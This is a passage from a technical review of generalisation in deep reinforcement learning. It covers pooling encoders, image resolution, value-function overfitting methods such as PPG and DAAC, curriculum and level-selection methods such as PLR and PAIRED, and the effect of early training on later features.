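If this is why pooling helps, it should help less in games where the camera follows the player, because the player is then always at the centre of the image. The results partly fit this. Of the games with such a camera, IMPALA-CNN had an early advantage in CoinRun and Ninja but not in CaveFlyer. In hard mode, Impoola overtook IMPALA-CNN in these games by the end of training. Reducing the grid to 2 by 2 instead of a single average matched IMPALA-CNN in the games with a moving camera and beat it in the others, where full averaging did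 better still.

Easier training may be another part of the explanation. Some units in a network produce almost no output and contribute little. The proportion of these units in the second convolutional layer rose during training in IMPALA-CNN but fell in Impoola. Trumpp and colleagues suspect that the very large layer after flattening weakens the training signal that reaches the early layers, but they have not shown this directly.

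### Sharper images

Pooling makes it practical to give the agent larger images. At Procgen's standard 64 by 64 pixels, it can be hard to tell which way the player's fish is facing in BigFish. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the games to draw the same scenes at resolutions from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels, so that a higher resolution added detail without showing more of the level.

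On Procgen's scale, where 1 is roughly the best possible score, Impoola's highest held-out score was 0.674, at 112 by 112 pixels. This was 28% higher than IMPALA-CNN's best, 0.527 at 80 by 80 pixels, which declined at higher resolutions. Resolution accounts for only part of the difference, since Impoola already scored about 0.57 at 64 by 64 pixels with a network half as wide.

The effect of resolution on generalisation is clearest in easy mode. For the widest Impoola network, the generalisation gap shrank from about 0.30 at 48 by 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112 by 112, mostly because held-out scores rose. But agents scored about 0.9 on their training levels at most resolutions, close to the maximum, so any improvement in their play would show up mainly on held-out levels.

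In hard mode, where agents had more room to improve, sharper images helped both networks on training and held-out levels. Trumpp and colleagues also trained Impoola on hard StarPilot levels at up to 256 by 256 pixels. Returns kept rising until 224 by 224, and the generalisation gap was small at every resolution. The improvement therefore seems to come more from seeing the game clearly than from reduced overfitting. The largest gains came in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball, StarPilot, Maze and Heist, which supports this reading. Gains were small in CoinRun, Chaser and Jumper, where the standard image already shows the important details.

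One of the study's smaller experiments is better evidence of regularisation. Cutting the number of units after IMPALA-CNN's flattening step from 256 to 50 lowered training scores and raised held-out scores. Faster learning cannot explain this, because the agents did worse on the levels they trained on. The same cut in Impoola also lowered training scores but raised held-out scores only slightly, and only with sharper images. Pooling may already provide most of the benefit of a narrow layer.

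Training on 112 by 112 pixel images took about 2.7 times as long as training on 64 by 64 images, with or without pooling, because the convolutional layers do most of the computation. Comparisons between encoders can also be unreliable. When Keshari tested a different encoder in 2026, one conclusion depended on the random choice of test levels and on the choice of statistical test.

### Why the value function may cause overfitting

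PPO agents that learn from images usually have one encoder with two outputs, the policy and the value function. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue that the two outputs need different information, and that learning what the value function needs makes the encoder overfit.

They give an example from Ninja, where the player earns 10 points for reaching a goal that is always to the right. Two levels begin with essentially the same scene, one against a black background and the other against a blue one. The right action is the same in both, but a trained agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50. With a discount factor of 0.999, the opening scenes are worth

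10 × 0.999²⁴ ≈ 9.76 and 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 9.51

Nothing in the opening scene shows how long the level is, so the network can predict both values correctly only by recognising the level, which it can do from the background colour. The value loss therefore encourages the encoder to associate a black background with a short level, and the policy, which uses the same features, may start to depend on them too.

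Raileanu and Fergus found signs of this memorisation. In one Ninja level, the values predicted by a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly as the agent approached the goal, as if it had memorised how many steps were left. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such pattern. They also found that agents trained on more levels predicted values less accurately but did better on new levels. This correlation is weaker evidence, because more levels make values harder to memorise and would improve generalisation anyway.

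In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) tried the obvious remedy of training separate policy and value networks. PPO then learned far more slowly and made no progress in many Procgen games. The value loss provides a steady signal from which an encoder can learn useful features, but a separate policy network has only the policy gradient, which is noisy and often close to zero.

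### Phasic policy gradient

Their algorithm, phasic policy gradient (PPG), lets the policy benefit from the value loss without constant interference. It alternates between two phases. During the policy phase, PPO's objective trains the policy network while a separate network learns the value function. After 32 rounds of this comes the auxiliary phase, in which an extra output on the policy network learns to predict values. The policy network now minimises

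½ · ( V_π(s) − target )² + β · KL( π_old(a|s) ‖ π(a|s) )

over all the experience from those 32 rounds. Here V_π is the extra output and π_old is the policy at the start of the phase. Minimising the first term teaches the encoder features that help to predict value, and minimising the second keeps the action probabilities almost unchanged.

In 2020, Cobbe and colleagues found that PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every Procgen game. They explain this partly by how often the policy and the value function can each reuse the same data. One pass over each batch was about right for the policy, while the value function benefited from several more. They trained and tested on the full range of levels, so their results show the speed of learning, not overfitting. A version with a single network, in which the value loss could change the shared layers only during the auxiliary phase, did almost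 as well, so the timing of the value updates seems to matter more than having two networks.

PPG also proved useful for generalisation. In the Procgen competition described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the top two teams in the generalisation category used variants of PPG. At least one of them also used data augmentation, so the results cannot be attributed to PPG alone.

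### Predicting advantages instead of values

Raileanu and Fergus wanted a training signal that was as steady as the value loss but did not push the encoder to recognise levels. They chose the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. In the Ninja example, wasting one step at the start loses about 0.01 points in both levels, although the levels' values differ by 0.25. Training the encoder to predict advantages therefore puts much less pressure on it to tell the levels apart.

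Their algorithm, decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC), has a separate value network. Its policy network maximises

J_DAAC = J_PPO + α_s · H(π) − α_a · ( A_θ(s,a) − Â )²

where J_PPO is PPO's clipped policy term, A_θ is the network's prediction of the advantage, Â is the advantage calculated with the help of the value network, and the two α's are weights.

A second version, IDAAC (the I stands for "invariant"), also tries to remove information about how far the agent has got. Another network, the discriminator, receives the features of two screens from the same episode and estimates the probability D that the first screen came earlier. The encoder learns to keep the discriminator guessing by minimising

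−½ log D − ½ log(1 − D)

This is smallest at D = ½. If nobody can tell from the features which screen came first, the features should carry little information about the number of steps left.

The table shows the results from 2021 as percentages of PPO's return on the same kind of level. Each method had 200 training levels and ten runs.

| Method | Training levels | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
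| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC did worse than PPG on training levels and better on held-out ones, as expected if it overfits less. It achieved higher returns than PPO on both. The discriminator added 1.4 points on held-out levels, well within the spread between runs.

Raileanu and Fergus also tested two variants in four games. One was DAAC with its policy network predicting values instead of advantages, and the other was PPO with an advantage output added to its shared network. Both did worse than standard DAAC on training levels as well as held-out ones, so the tests do not isolate an effect on overfitting.

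### A shared network that generalises better

Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a different ranking from the 2021 DAAC results, which used settings chosen for each game. With one setting for all 16 games, DAAC's held-out return was 136.7% of PPO's and PPG's was 160.3%. In Miner, DAAC scored 4.4 and PPO scored 9.2.

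Their own algorithm, delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), did best, scoring 184.5%, although its policy and value function share one encoder. In the policy phase, it updates the policy while a penalty limits changes to the value estimates. In the auxiliary phase, it trains the value function on much more stored experience while another penalty limits changes to the policy. Also training the network to recognise valid transitions between screens raised the score to 202.2%.

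Moon and colleagues accept that value functions memorise, but attribute this to how the functions are trained. They measured how often a weight change that improves the value estimate for one situation also improves it for another. With PPG, this happened less often as the number of training levels increased, which suggests that the network was memorising values one by one. It happened more often with DCPG. DCPG's value estimates also start out too low because they lag behind an improving policy, much as if a penalty were keeping them low.

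Some of DCPG's advantage comes from faster learning. In BigFish and Climber, it reached PPG's final held-out return in 20% of the training steps. But DCPG's success also shows that a shared encoder can generalise well.

### What the separated networks learn

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the original diagnosis more directly. They measured the mutual information I(Z;L) between a network's features Z and the identity of the level L. This is zero if the features contain no information about the level, and rises to ln N if they perfectly identify which of N equally likely training levels it is.

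When they split PPO's shared encoder in two, this quantity fell by 20% in the policy network and rose by 35% in the value network. Raileanu and Fergus's argument predicts exactly this. Garcin and colleagues also proved a link to the generalisation gap:

gap ≤ √( 2D² · I(Z;L) / N )

Here Z is the policy network's features, and D is a constant large enough that every expected return lies between −D/2 and D/2. If the features identify each of 200 levels perfectly, I(Z;L) is about 5.3 and the gap is at most 0.23D. A 20% reduction in I(Z;L) lowers this limit by only about 11%. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so the actual gap might not change at all.

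Separating the networks improved PPO's returns on both training and held-out levels. The separated version still beat a shared network with four times as many parameters, so its advantage did not come from size. This conflicts with the 2020 finding that PPO barely learns with separate networks, and no experiment has yet explained the difference. Whether separation helps may depend on other training settings.

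Two of the findings complicate the case for DAAC. Training the policy network to predict advantages made no noticeable difference to performance. And PPG does well even though it trains the policy network to predict values, which should encourage it to recognise levels. Garcin and colleagues propose that this works because PPG uses large, varied batches, from which the network can learn what makes a situation valuable in any level. Wang et al. (2023), in *PPG Reloaded*, had already found that diverse data was important to PPG's performance. On this view, whether the encoder learns something that holds across levels matters more than whether it predicts values or advantages.

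### Memory

A memory gives the network another way to recognise a level. In 2019 Cobbe and colleagues added an LSTM (long short-term memory), which passes a list of numbers from each step to the next and learns what to keep in it, to IMPALA-CNN. They tested this network on RandomMazes, a companion game to CoinRun. The agent sees only its surroundings in RandomMazes. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 92.09% of them but only 68.13% of new ones.

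That gap of 24 points is almost twice IMPALA-CNN's gap in CoinRun with the same number of training levels. The LSTM may explain part of the difference, because an agent that recognises a maze from its first few turns can recall the rest of the route. But the games differ in other ways, and no agent without a memory played RandomMazes for comparison.

An agent with the same network needed far fewer levels to generalise in CoinRun-Platforms, where the player searches a large level for several coins. With 100 training levels, it scored 14.04 on those levels and 2.22 on new ones. With 6,400, the scores were 11.71 and 11.38, so the gap had almost closed. In RandomMazes, the gap was still about 15 points with 8,000 mazes.

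An agent playing CoinRun needs to know its speed, which a single image does not show, so Cobbe and colleagues normally painted the speed into a corner of the screen. When they gave the agent a memory or several successive images instead, it generalised less well. It also learned more slowly, so overfitting may not be the only cause.

Ghosh and colleagues showed in 2021 that the best policy for unfamiliar levels usually needs a memory, so leaving memory out is not a general solution. What the agent learns to do with its memory may matter more than whether it has one. In 2023, ExpGen's exploring policy relied on a memory and still did almost as well in new mazes as in its training mazes.

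## Training in stages of rising difficulty

In most of the experiments so far, the agent trained on randomly drawn levels, each equally likely throughout training. Some researchers think this wastes much of the training. An untrained agent may never reach a reward on a hard level, so it has nothing to learn from, while an agent that has mastered easier levels can build on what it learned there. On this view, agents generalise better when they are trained on tasks in a suitable order.

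Training in stages of rising difficulty is older than deep reinforcement learning. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) traces it to simulated car racing, where researchers evolved neural networks to drive. A network evolved on one track learned to drive only that track. When the researchers gradually added harder tracks, they got networks that could drive many tracks well, including some too hard to learn from scratch. They called this incremental evolution, and others later reinvented it as curriculum learning.

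### What can grow during training

"Incremental learning" can mean that the tasks get harder, that the agent gets more levels, that the environment gains new situations and actions, or that the network grows. There is much less evidence on how the last two affect performance on held-out levels.

*Incremental Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Adaptive ϵ-Greedy Exploration* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied environments that gain states and actions while everything the agent has already learned stays true. A self-driving car might first learn to follow lanes and later have to handle traffic lights. In one experiment on 14 Atari games, a Rainbow agent started with six actions and received the other twelve in three batches. Its final mean score was 3.23, compared with 5.02 for a Rainbow agent that had all 18 actions from the start. The staged agent probably did worse because new actions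 start with low estimated values, so the agent rarely tries them.

Ding and colleagues' own exploration method, which favours the actions the agent has tried least in each situation, raised the score to 6.11. They did not run it with all the actions available from the start, so this is evidence for better exploration and not for staging. They also tested the agents in the same games the agents had trained on.

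In *Runtime-Incremental Transformer for Reinforcement-Learning-Based Adaptive Control*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) trained a transformer to adjust the controller of a two-jointed robot arm whose friction depends on its recent motion. A transformer uses units called attention heads to combine information from different moments. Their transformer started with one head and added others during training, up to a limit of eight. Each new head began with its output weights at zero, so adding it did not disturb the policy. All 30 training runs succeeded, whereas an earlier controller with a fixed number of heads had failed in four out of ten runs on the hardest setting.

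The final size of the network does not explain this. With a limit of two heads, the arm's tracking error at the middle setting was 57% below that of a conventional controller, compared with 51% below for eight heads and 44% below for sixteen, though the differences between these limits are within the margin of error. Adding heads faster or more slowly than usual caused one run in five to fail. Cirrincione and Fagiolini conclude that the gradual growth acts as a curriculum, but the tests did not include a fixed network with two heads, which might have done just as well. The test loads also came from the same range as the training loads, so the experiment was not designed to detect overfitting.

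### More levels as a curriculum

A larger set of training levels can act as a curriculum even if nobody puts the levels in order. The best example is CoinRun-Platforms, in which each coin is worth 1 point and collecting every coin in a level earns another 9. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on it for 2 billion steps in 2019, with these average returns:

| Training levels | Return on training levels | Return on held-out levels |
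|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 |
| 400 | 12.16 | 5.74 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 |
| 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 |
| 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 |
| 102,400 | 13.84 | 13.75 |
| 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 |
| Unlimited | 15.96 | 15.89 |

As the number of levels grows, training return first falls, as it would in supervised learning, because 1,600 levels are harder to memorise than 100. It then rises, and the agent that could not memorise any levels has the highest training return. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this rise, and a similar one in Procgen, to skills that carry over from one level to another. The game has no difficulty setting, but some levels happen to be far easier than others.

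Little of the later improvement comes from reduced overfitting. The generalisation gap had almost disappeared by 25,600 levels, yet held-out return rose by another 3.68 points after that. The agents were also still improving when training stopped, so the table partly reflects how fast they learned. With unlimited levels, they needed about 6 billion steps to plateau at a score of around 20. Every agent drew its levels at random, so the experiment shows the value of variety but does not test the effect of order.

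### Raising the difficulty after each win

Justesen and colleagues controlled the order in which the agent trained on easier and harder levels. They wrote level generators for four games, each with a difficulty setting d between 0 and 1. Higher settings made the layout more complex and added enemies or objects to collect. The agent played a newly generated level in every episode, and even the easiest settings allowed around 10⁸ different levels.

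Their method, Progressive PCG (for "procedural content generation"), starts with d = 0. It adds 0.01 after each win and subtracts 0.01 after each loss. If the agent wins with probability p, the expected change is

0.01 · p − 0.01 · (1 − p) = 0.01 · (2p − 1)

The difficulty tends to rise while the agent wins more than half of its episodes and to fall while it wins fewer. The agent needs 100 more wins than losses to get from the easiest levels to the hardest.

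The table shows the average scores from 2018 on new levels of the highest difficulty. The comparison agent had trained only on levels of that difficulty.

| Game | Progressive PCG | Always the hardest levels | Random actions | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Zelda | 4.51 | 4.38 | 0.22 | 6.87 |
| Solarfox | 21.40 | 32.43 | −4.55 | 51.83 |
| Boulderdash | 4.86 | 8.32 | 3.71 | 29.80 |

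The game Frogs provides the strongest evidence for training in stages. The player has to cross roads and rivers to reach a goal, and an untrained agent almost never reaches it on the hardest levels. The agent that started with easy levels won 57% of the hard ones, while the agent that started with hard levels won none. But neither agent won any of the five human-designed Frogs levels, so the first had learned to play only the kind of level its generator produced.

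In Zelda, a dungeon game, Progressive PCG had a clear lead on the hardest generated levels after 60 million training steps (4.28 against 3.56), but most of that lead had disappeared by 100 million steps, so it mainly made learning faster on these levels. The benefit was larger on the five human-designed levels, where its final scores averaged 2.41 against 1.39.

The method failed in Boulderdash because the difficulty rule depended on winning, and the agent learned to score well but not to win. Winning requires collecting at least ten gems and then reaching the exit. The difficulty stalled at about 0.2, so the agent never practised on hard levels. On human-designed levels it averaged a score of 1.77, slightly below the 2.05 from random actions. It also never reached the hardest levels in Solarfox, though the comparison there rests on a single run of the fixed-difficulty agent.

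The result in Frogs shows that an agent needs some easy levels. It does not show that they have to come first, because Justesen and colleagues did not train an agent on a random mixture of easy and hard levels.

### Choosing levels by prediction error

Progressive PCG requires a generator with a difficulty setting, which many games lack. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, proposed a method that only needs to be able to load a level again from its seed. Prioritised level replay (PLR) gives each level a score based on how wrong the value function was the last time the agent played it. The error at step t is

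δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and the level's score is the average, over all steps of the episode, of

| δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … |

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count.

The score should be highest for levels at the edge of the agent's ability. On a level that is far too hard, the agent always fails, the value function learns to predict failure, and the error is small. The error is also small on a level the agent has mastered. It is large on levels where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because no single prediction fits both outcomes. As the agent improves, harder levels should come to have the highest scores, which produces a curriculum without any measure of difficulty.

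PLR picks a level to replay with probability

P = (1 − ρ) · P_score + ρ · P_stale

P_score is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the level with the highest score has rank 1. P_stale is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level. On Procgen, both ρ and β were 0.1. This makes the exponent 10, so the second-ranked level gets only 1/1,024 of the weight of the first, and about 90% of replays go to whichever level is ranked first at the time. The other 10% keep old scores up to date. PLR brought no gain when it used only the scores or only the time since the last visit.

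PLR was tested in 2020 with 200 training levels per game and ten runs. Its mean return on held-out levels was 128.3% of the return from choosing training levels uniformly, and the improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. PLR also raised training returns and narrowed the average generalisation gap. Another method, which prioritises levels where the agent's return has recently been changing, reached 103.0% of the uniform-sampling return on held-out levels.

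PLR combined well with data augmentation. In the same experiments, the version of DrAC that chooses its augmentation automatically reached 129.8%, and the two methods together reached 176.4%. The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the methods address different faults. However, about 50 points of the 76-point gain come from Dodgeball, where return rose from 1.7 to 10.3, and BigFish, where it rose from 3.7 to 14.3.

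To test whether PLR produced a curriculum, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel used MiniGrid mazes whose difficulty they knew but did not give to PLR. PLR shifted towards harder mazes as training went on, though in the hardest task this began only after about 4,000 updates. Even so, a PLR agent with 6,000 training mazes eventually did better on new ones than an agent that drew uniformly from all of the roughly 4 billion possible mazes. Variety alone cannot explain that result, so it is some of the best evidence that the choice of levels matters.

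### Designing levels to maximise regret

PLR can only choose among levels that a generator happens to produce. In unsupervised environment design, a "teacher" creates or selects levels to suit the agent's current ability. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced the idea with an algorithm called PAIRED, which trains three networks. A designer builds the levels, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, play them. The protagonist is the agent that the experimenters want to train. The designer's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, the difference between the best achievable return and its own:

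regret ≈ (antagonist's best return) − (protagonist's average return)

In PAIRED, the designer earns nothing for a maze with no way to the goal, because both the protagonist and the antagonist fail. A designer that simply tried to make the protagonist fail would build such mazes. PAIRED's designer also earns nothing for a level that both agents solve equally well. If faster solutions earn more reward, its best choice is the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Once the protagonist learns to solve such levels, the designer has to find harder ones.

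Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret when the three agents are in equilibrium, meaning that the protagonist can't do better by changing its policy, and the designer and antagonist can't do better even by changing theirs together. Training may never reach such an equilibrium, though.

In experiments from 2020, the protagonist agent solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of its attempts and a larger maze in 18%. An agent trained on randomly placed blocks never solved either. Part of the advantage probably came from the content of the training levels rather than their order, because randomly placed blocks rarely form long corridors.

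The designer is hard to train. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, point out that it must set more than 169 parameters to build one maze before it receives any reward. They found that the entropy of its policy collapsed before training was complete, so it produced only a narrow range of designs. One of their remedies was a large entropy bonus for the designer and both agents. Some researchers blame a similar early collapse in the agents' own policies for poor generalisation.

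Mediratta and colleagues found another failure in a car-racing game. The protagonist fell behind early on, so the designer could earn its reward with very simple tracks that only the antagonist could drive. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not complete a plain round track, although the antagonist had learned to do so with the same algorithm on the same tracks. This is one sign that poor early experience can do lasting harm. The researchers had the protagonist imitate the antagonist as well as learn from its own reward. With this and their other changes, PAIRED matched or beat the best methods of 2023.

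Most of those methods had no trained designer. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and Parker-Holder, 2021) showed that PLR and PAIRED are special cases of one framework, and derived a version of PLR with a guarantee like PAIRED's. In this version, called robust PLR, the agent plays new random levels so that the algorithm can score them, but learns only from the levels it replays. It therefore learns from less data, but should get closer to the equilibrium. Another method, ACCEL, makes small random changes to high-scoring levels and keeps the results that also score highly.

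### Do the scores find the right levels?

All these methods rely on estimates of regret, because nobody knows the best achievable return in a complex level. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task. Both were poor guides to what the agent could still learn. One correlated slightly with how often the agent already succeeded, and the other gave high scores to many levels that the agent had mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is too inaccurate when the robot sees only a small part of its surroundings.

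They proposed a simpler score, learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability p, then

learnability = p · (1 − p)

Learnability is the agent's success rate on a level multiplied by its failure rate. The success rate is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and the failure rate is the room for improvement. Learnability is 0.25 when the agent wins half the time, 0.09 when it wins nine times out of ten, and 0 when it always wins or always loses. Sampling for learnability (SFL) regularly tests the agent on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability. By default, half of the training levels come from this set and the other half are random.

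In 2024, Rutherford and colleagues found that with a single robot, all the methods, including random sampling, had similar average success rates on new levels. SFL did better on the levels where each agent did worst. With four robots, SFL beat random sampling but the older methods did not. The theory behind regret held up better than the estimates of it. In the single-robot task, where the researchers could calculate something close to true regret, it worked about as well as learnability.

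SFL also has limits, since it needs extra play to measure success rates and applies only to deterministic tasks with a clear win or loss. Later work has nevertheless adopted learnability, including *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), which uses it to select levels. A harder problem is that a random generator may almost never produce a useful level in a large environment. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that replay methods fail in larger environments for this reason. It returns to a trained designer, but this one builds each level while the agent explores it and so gets more frequent feedback.

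### Easy levels without a curriculum

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) is the strongest recent comparison with random sampling, and it includes the control that was missing in 2018. It compared 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, with five runs for each combination. All 14 used the same PPO agent and the same number of training steps on a given robot. Eight numbers describe each terrain, including its slope, step height and gap width, and a difficulty setting shrinks these features towards flat ground.

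Three of the methods chose terrain at random, without adapting it to the robot. One used the full range, another used only easy terrain (difficulty 0.1), and the third gave each terrain a random difficulty between 0 and 1. The "terrain curriculum", which roboticists already use widely, works much like Progressive PCG. It moves a group of robots to a harder version of their terrain when at least half of them succeed, and to an easier one when they do not get far enough.

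The table shows success rates in per cent for two of the robots, Go1 and Barkour. The random terrain has a difficulty of 0.25. The held-out terrain consists of structured types, such as staircases and trenches, that no method used in training.

| Choice of training terrain | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full range | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
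| Random, easy only | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Random, mixed difficulty | 61.2 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| Robust PLR | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| Robust PLR scored by learnability | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

On random terrain, training only on easy ground did about as well as the best curricula for both Go1 and Barkour. On held-out terrain, order seems to matter more. For Go1, switching from the full range to mixed difficulty added 12.3 points, and the terrain curriculum added another 3.3. For Barkour, the gains were 11.9 and 8.6. On a third robot, W01-TEK, the curriculum added only 0.4 points over mixed difficulty. Including easy levels, in any order, therefore accounts for more than half of the curriculum's advantage over full-range sampling on Go1 and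 Barkour, and for nearly all of it on W01-TEK.

Gilewicz and colleagues also tested the robots on random terrain of full difficulty. Full-range sampling trains on this kind of terrain, yet it did significantly worse than the best method on every robot. It also supplied new terrain throughout training, so the robots had no fixed set of levels to memorise. Its weakness must therefore lie in how well the robots learned, and the benefit of adding easier terrain does not come from reducing overfitting in the usual sense.

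No method was best in every case. Across five robots and four sets of test terrain, the terrain curriculum was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best in 13 of 20 cases and ACCEL in 11, while full-range sampling and robust PLR never were. Robust PLR beat full-range sampling on Go1 and Barkour, but not on the other three robots. When PAIRED's protagonist imitated the antagonist, PAIRED's success rate on the random terrain in the table changed by at most 1.3 points on any robot. When each agent imitated the other, PAIRED gave the best results of any method on Spot but almost never succeeded on Go2.

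## Whether early training harms later generalisation

Staged training relies on early lessons helping with later ones, but there is evidence that early training can leave a network with features that generalise badly, and that long training on better data may not replace them. A curriculum could therefore raise an agent's return but leave it worse on new levels than a fresh network trained to the same skill level.

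The problem also arises outside staged training, because an agent's data change even when its levels stay the same. At first the agent acts almost at random and sees only the area near the start. As it improves, it reaches new situations, and the correct values of the old ones change with the policy. The value function also learns partly from its own estimates, which keep changing. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call such changes transient because they fade as the policy settles.

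### A bad start in image classification

Changing how an agent trains also changes what it explores, so Igl and his co-authors first tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They trained each network for 2,500 epochs (passes through the data). The last 1,500 always used the full set with correct labels, but the first 1,000 differed:

- With a growing dataset, the network began with a small fraction of the photographs and received more after every epoch. It saw the early ones repeatedly, so that the number of weight updates per epoch stayed the same.
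- With wrong labels, every photograph began with a random incorrect label, and the experimenters corrected a fixed number after each epoch.
- With noisy labels, they did the same but drew new incorrect labels every epoch.

The growing dataset simulates how an agent gradually sees more of its environment, and the bad labels simulate the errors that an inaccurate value function introduces into the policy gradient. The table shows the final errors.

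| First 1,000 epochs | Training error (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset, correct labels | 0.17 | 14.8 |
| Noisy labels | 0.19 | 16.8 |
| Wrong labels | 0.20 | 19.2 |
| Growing dataset | 0.18 | 23.4 |

All four networks eventually fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, but the three with a bad start did worse on new ones. Their test accuracy had levelled off, so a little more training would not have closed the gap. The growing dataset, which is the closest match to adding levels during training, did the most harm, although all its labels were correct. But the experimenters did not add easy photographs first, so the result concerns the amount of early data and not its difficulty.

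### The legacy-feature hypothesis

Igl and colleagues propose that a network tends to reuse features it already has instead of learning new ones. For example, a network first trained on only a few photographs might learn that a blue background means a ship. This is often right on the full dataset too, so with further training the network may keep the feature and add others for the exceptions. A network trained on the full dataset from the start would have learned the shape of a ship instead.

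If so, the most harmful early features should be those that are useful enough for the network to keep but worse than others it could have learned. Useless features should do little damage, because the network is unlikely to reuse them. To test this, the experimenters trained networks for 700 epochs on altered data, varying the fraction left unaltered, and then for 800 epochs on the full, correct dataset. After each phase, they froze the encoder and trained only a new final layer on the full dataset to measure how useful the encoder's features were.

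Early features that supported a test accuracy of about 30% hardly affected the final result, while features that supported about 60% made it markedly worse. The networks with these moderately useful features also ended up relying on more features, as the hypothesis predicts. The difference in final results counts against the simpler explanation that early training made the networks less flexible, for instance by leaving many units inactive, since that should have harmed the networks with useless features too.

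Later work supports parts of this account. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports that a network's features change less when successive tasks are more similar, as they would if the network were reusing them. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes a related way early training can do harm. If a network learns early to ignore some aspect of its input, that aspect produces almost no activity and so only weak gradients, which makes it hard for the network to learn later that the aspect matters.

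The damage need not be permanent, however. Igl's networks had a constant learning rate and no batch normalisation. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, focus on the effective learning rate, which for the Adam optimiser is roughly

learning rate / size of the weights

If the weights double in size, the same update changes the network about half as much, so old features become harder to overwrite. Lyle's group trained image classifiers on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for another 70. When the researchers held the size of the weights fixed and raised the learning rate again for the second phase, all the classifiers reached the same test accuracy. Raising the learning rate repeatedly early in training also improved returns on Atari games, but those experiments had no held-out levels.

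### Relearning with ITER

A teacher network with poor features can still give good answers on its training data. Iterated relearning, or ITER, uses those answers to train a replacement:

1. Train the current network, the teacher, with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO.
2. Create a student network with new random weights.
3. Distil the teacher into the student by training the student to give the same action probabilities and values on the teacher's data.
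4. Discard the teacher and continue with the student.
5. Repeat.

Copying the teacher's weights would be faster but would also copy its features. The student minimises

L = α_π · KL( π_teacher ‖ π_student ) + α_V · ( V_teacher − V_student )² + L_PG + λ · L_TD

The first two terms penalise disagreement with the teacher. L_PG and L_TD are the usual losses for improving the policy and the value function, adjusted because the teacher chose the actions. The weights α_π and α_V start at 1 and 0.5 respectively and shrink to zero during distillation, so the student gradually moves from imitation to learning from reward. ITER did worse without L_PG and L_TD.

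Ideally, the teacher would stop learning while the student caught up, but that would require extra experience. In the main version of ITER, the student learns from each batch at the same time as the teacher, so the student's targets still move, though much less than for an agent learning from scratch. An alternative that stored old batches for the student performed about as well.

In 2020 Igl and colleagues tested ITER on six Procgen games, with 500 training levels and five runs per game. ITER achieved a higher average held-out return than PPO alone. It also improved their information-bottleneck method, IBAC. All the agents used weight decay, so ordinary regularisation had not removed the problem. Each run of 250 million frames allowed only two replacements, because initial training took 50 million frames and each distillation took 70 million.

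Climber provides the best evidence, because held-out return rose while training return did not, so better play on the training levels cannot explain the gain. In BigFish, both returns rose, so faster learning may explain some or all of the held-out gain.

ITER also raised returns in Multiroom, a grid world where the agent must pass through one to four connected rooms to reach a goal. The advantage was larger with more rooms, and Igl's group suggest this is because agents learn to solve those harder layouts later, when the effects of earlier training have built up. But every episode had a new random layout and the test used the same generator, so this result shows more efficient learning and does not measure a generalisation gap.

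### Distillation may help by itself

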